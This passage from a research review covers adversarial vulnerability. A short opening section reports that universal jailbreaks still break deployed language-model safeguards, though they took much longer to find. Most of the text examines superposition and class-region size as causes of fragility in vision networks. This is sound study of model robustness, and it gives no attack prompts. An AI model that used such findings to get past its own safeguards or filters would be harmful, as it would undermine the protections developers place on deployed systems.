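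This work provides little evidence on whether a state space language model would resist jailbreaks better than a transformer. Mamba-130M had no safety training, and the detector used only its embedding table, not its state space layers. A useful comparison would give a state space model and a transformer the same pretraining and safety training, then develop new attacks against each.

### Safeguards on deployed systems

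The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, so safeguards on deployed models still fail, but breaking them can take much more work than before. Davies reported that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a 42-fold increase.

These tests don't show whether architecture or size explains this increase, or the large differences in cost that FAR.AI found between models. Developers change the network, the pretraining data and the safety training from one model to the next. Howe and colleagues note that developers probably also use separate models to screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak must then get past both the filters and the model's own training, so either may explain a rise in the time needed.

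These figures also don't show whether defenders are gaining in Howe and colleagues' sense. A 42-fold rise in the attacker's effort would be a good result if the developer had put ten times as much into defence (a slope of about 1.6), but a poor one if it had put in a thousand times as much (about 0.5). To calculate the real slope, evaluators would need to know how much developers put into safeguards for each model.

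## Measurements inside trained networks

Most of the experiments so far changed the data, the network or the loss and then counted successful attacks. Other researchers have looked inside trained networks for a property that makes them vulnerable. They have measured how a layer stores its features and how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each category.

### More features than dimensions

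A layer's output is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers who study networks from the inside often assume that each feature of the input, such as a floppy ear, has its own direction in this space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction.

A layer with 500 numbers can have only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. When directions overlap, a change in one feature also changes the values the network computes for others, which is called interference.

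As an example, suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions. Each feature is the evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network stores feature 1 in the direction (1, 0), feature 2 in (0, 1) and feature 3 in (0.71, −0.71). A class's score is how far the stored point lies along the direction of its feature.

| Evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 |
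|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The attacker has added a little evidence for class 3, and the network's prediction has changed from class 2 to class 1, although the correct class is still 2. With a third dimension, the network could have given each feature its own direction, and the change would have raised only the score for class 3.

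Whether overlap does this kind of damage depends on the arrangement of the directions as well as their number. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, extra evidence for class 3 lowers the other two scores equally, and the class with the most evidence always gets the highest score.

### Changing the overlap, then the robustness

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. When they made each feature rarer in the data, the networks stored more features per dimension. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

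Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated this with a standard gradient-based attack on networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then tested whether making networks harder to attack would also reduce superposition, by training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, the networks trained this way stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack.

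The first half of this evidence is not a clean test, because Gorton and Lewis changed the amount of superposition by changing the data. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others.

Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so researchers could test only whether adversarial training reduces it in such networks. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with versions adversarially trained against image changes of three sizes. For each network, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to reconstruct a layer's output from a few entries in a long list of learned features. More superposition should make this reconstruction harder. The autoencoders' error was smaller for more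 robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones, an average of 351 instead of 126 in the last group of layers.

The autoencoder's error is only indirect evidence of how much a network's features overlap, because the activations might also be easier to reconstruct if the network kept less detail about each picture.

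Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a less tidy result. They counted the features in a layer with the formula

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p·log p,

and p is each feature's share of the total activity. Four equally active features count as 4. If one has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, the count is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

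Adversarial training raised this count on tasks with two categories, in some cases to double, and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. If superposition were the cause of fragility, the count should always fall. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. The rise in the deep layers disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width.

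A network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases. This need not contradict the ResNet18 result, since ImageNet has 1,000 categories and harder tasks lowered the count. But Bereska and colleagues warn that different autoencoder settings can produce different counts for the same network, so comparisons between the two studies are uncertain.

### Predicting attacks from the overlap

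If attacks exploit interference, the arrangement of features should predict what an attack looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in a small linear network that has to pick the class with the most evidence. They proved that the best way to raise the score of class k relative to class j is to change each input i in proportion to

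v_i · (w_k − w_j),

where v_i is the direction in which the network stores that input, and w_k and w_j are the directions along which it reads the two classes. In the three-feature example, an attack from class 2 to class 1 should change features 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. The unrelated third feature is the most effective one to change.

Ordinary gradient-based attacks closely matched the predicted direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell steeply.

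| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Results from the small network also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in a way that favoured one arrangement, 98% transferred.

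Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the eight classes that were neither its source nor its target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The same trend appeared in a ResNet-50 and in an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutions.

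However, predicting an attack's side effects doesn't show why the attack works. The next table gives the transformers' accuracy at each width of the narrow layer, under attacks that change each colour value by up to 2/255.

| Dimensions before the output | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Between the first row and the last, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, while the attack success rate rose slightly, from about 80% to 85%. Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that fragility is not just a lack of capacity. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap in the last layer is the main reason attacks on these networks succeed. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the study has only preliminary measurements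 of those layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

### Where superposition comes from

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network stores feature 1 as a positive number and feature 2 as a negative one. It then applies a ReLU to the stored number to get feature 1, and to the negative of that number to get feature 2. Both readings are exact if only one feature is present, but if both are present at full strength, they cancel and both readings are zero.

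Suppose each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other. A network that ignored feature 2 would be wrong about it 5% of the time, while one that stores both features in a shared dimension is wrong only when they occur together, in 0.25% of inputs. Sharing is therefore better on average. But an attacker can add a little of feature 2 to any input that contains feature 1, which lowers the network's reading of feature 1.

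This solution depends on two aspects of the architecture, the single dimension and the ReLU, which removes the unwanted negative reading. Without the ReLU, storing feature 1 would always produce a false reading of −1 for feature 2. Elhage and colleagues found that linear networks of this kind never gain by storing more features than they have dimensions.

Whether features share a dimension also depends on the data. If two features were always present together, sharing would fail on every input. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments with three features and two dimensions, the network might ignore the third feature, pair it with another, or give it its own dimension and make the other two share. The outcome depended on how rare the features were and how much each mattered to the loss.

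The objective does penalise overlap, contrary to what one might expect. For a linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the loss roughly as

Σ I_i·(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j·(W_j · W_i)²,

where W_i is the direction for feature i and I_i is its importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second sum, over all pairs of different features, is the penalty for interference. With a ReLU and rare features, most of that penalty disappears, because the features seldom interfere on ordinary inputs. Gorton and Lewis describe the difference as one between average and worst-case interference, though they offer this as an intuition and not a derivation. Their adversarially trained networks support it: with the same width and equally rare features, a loss that included attacks led to less superposition.

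The architecture sets how many dimensions are available, but training affects how many the network uses, so extra width doesn't guarantee separate directions either. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions in the layer before the output and varied the weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in that layer fell from 29 to six, and the correlation between overlap and attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

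### Overlap or non-robust features

On the superposition account, adversarial vulnerability comes from how a network stores features, so the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute the vulnerability to patterns in the data.

The small networks show that overlap can cause fragility by itself. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the inputs are plain evidence for each class, and the researchers recalculated the correct answer after every attack, so no hidden pattern made the network's answer under attack right. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, a linear classifier is fragile even though it stores nothing in a narrow layer, so fragility can also arise without overlap.

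Ilyas and colleagues' strongest evidence is that networks learn correct categories from attacked pictures with wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis's explanation is that an attack activates combinations of useful features that interfere with the target. A new network could presumably learn from those combinations only if it responded to them much as the attacked network does. Correlated data could produce that similarity, as it did in the transfer experiment, but neither superposition study repeated the wrong-label experiment.

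Superposition fits Nakkiran's "bugs" more easily. Those attacks fooled one network but not others with the same architecture and training data, as one would expect if each network had its own accidental overlaps between features. Both accounts could therefore be right about different attacks on the same classifier.

### The region a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues measured a different property. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%, including images that look like noise to people.

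To sample the region, they start with an image of random noise and change it by gradient ascent until the network's confidence passes the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the region's dimension in two ways.

The first estimate, the participation ratio, finds the directions in which the samples vary and the variance λ in each one. The dimension is then

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is typically 2^(1/d) times the first, which is 2 times on a line but only 1.035 times in 20 dimensions. This method needs very many samples when d is large, so it gives only a lower bound on the dimension of the networks' regions.

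The table compares participation ratios for the networks' regions with those for real photographs of a single category.

| Network | Values per picture | Network's region | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-sized pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

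The second method gives a dimension of about 20 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the WideResNet's regions. CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers defined each region as the pictures that match a description above a set threshold. A string of meaningless letters produced a region with about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

These figures measure how widely the samples spread. Strictly speaking, nearly every such region has the full number of dimensions, because a picture well above the threshold can change slightly in any direction and stay above it. The figures also depend on the starting noise. By the same formula, a million pictures of pure noise would score about 3,063, so the WideResNet's samples are spread about as widely as the noise they came from, and gradient ascent evidently had to move them very little.

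### Why a larger region should be closer

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with more dimensions fills more of the space, so any picture is likely to be near it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Two random pictures differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 along each axis, or 512 in total for CIFAR-10. A wide ellipsoid already covers the difference along its own d directions, so only the other D − d directions contribute. With d = 20, the first term is about 509. With d = 3,060, it is 2. The second term applies when the ellipsoid is too small to reach the picture.

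In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a change of 8/255 in every colour value has a length of only 1.7. The ellipsoid model therefore explains why more dimensions should bring a region closer, but not why real adversarial changes are so small. Unlike the theorems about high-dimensional inputs, it concerns the dimension of the region, which training can change while the pictures stay the same size.

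### Eighteen networks compared

If the argument is right, robust networks should have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the distance to the region grew from both random noise and real photographs. A smaller set of ImageNet networks gave similar results.

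The regions of the most robust networks were still far larger than the variation in real photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for a few classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from them looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Samples from most other regions looked like noise.

Large regions appear in convolutional networks and in CLIP's transformer, and under both the usual classification loss and CLIP's contrastive loss. So they don't require a particular architecture, and switching between these two ordinary objectives doesn't remove them. They are smaller in networks trained to resist attacks, which suggests that the worst-case objective reduces their size. But the 18 networks also differ in design, size and training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the objective.

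This also does not establish that large regions cause fragility. Reducing fragility could instead shrink the regions, because once training stops small changes to a picture of a dog from getting it classified as a cat, the "cat" region can no longer extend as close to pictures of dogs. Adversarial training could also change region size and fragility independently.

The measurements may create part of the correlation. If gradient ascent moves the noise only a short distance, the samples stay widely spread, which tends to produce a high participation ratio. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on test pictures they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.

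One of the 18 networks fits a simple version of the theory poorly. Its robust accuracy is 43%, yet its regions have participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can evidently be considerably robust while some of its regions still spread through nearly all of the available dimensions.

A direct test would train two networks of the same design on the same pictures, with one given an added penalty that shrinks its regions without using adversarial examples. If new attacks then needed much larger changes to fool that network, the size of the regions would be a cause of fragility and not only a sign of it. Salvatore and colleagues propose new training methods to reduce the dimension, but they did not run this experiment.
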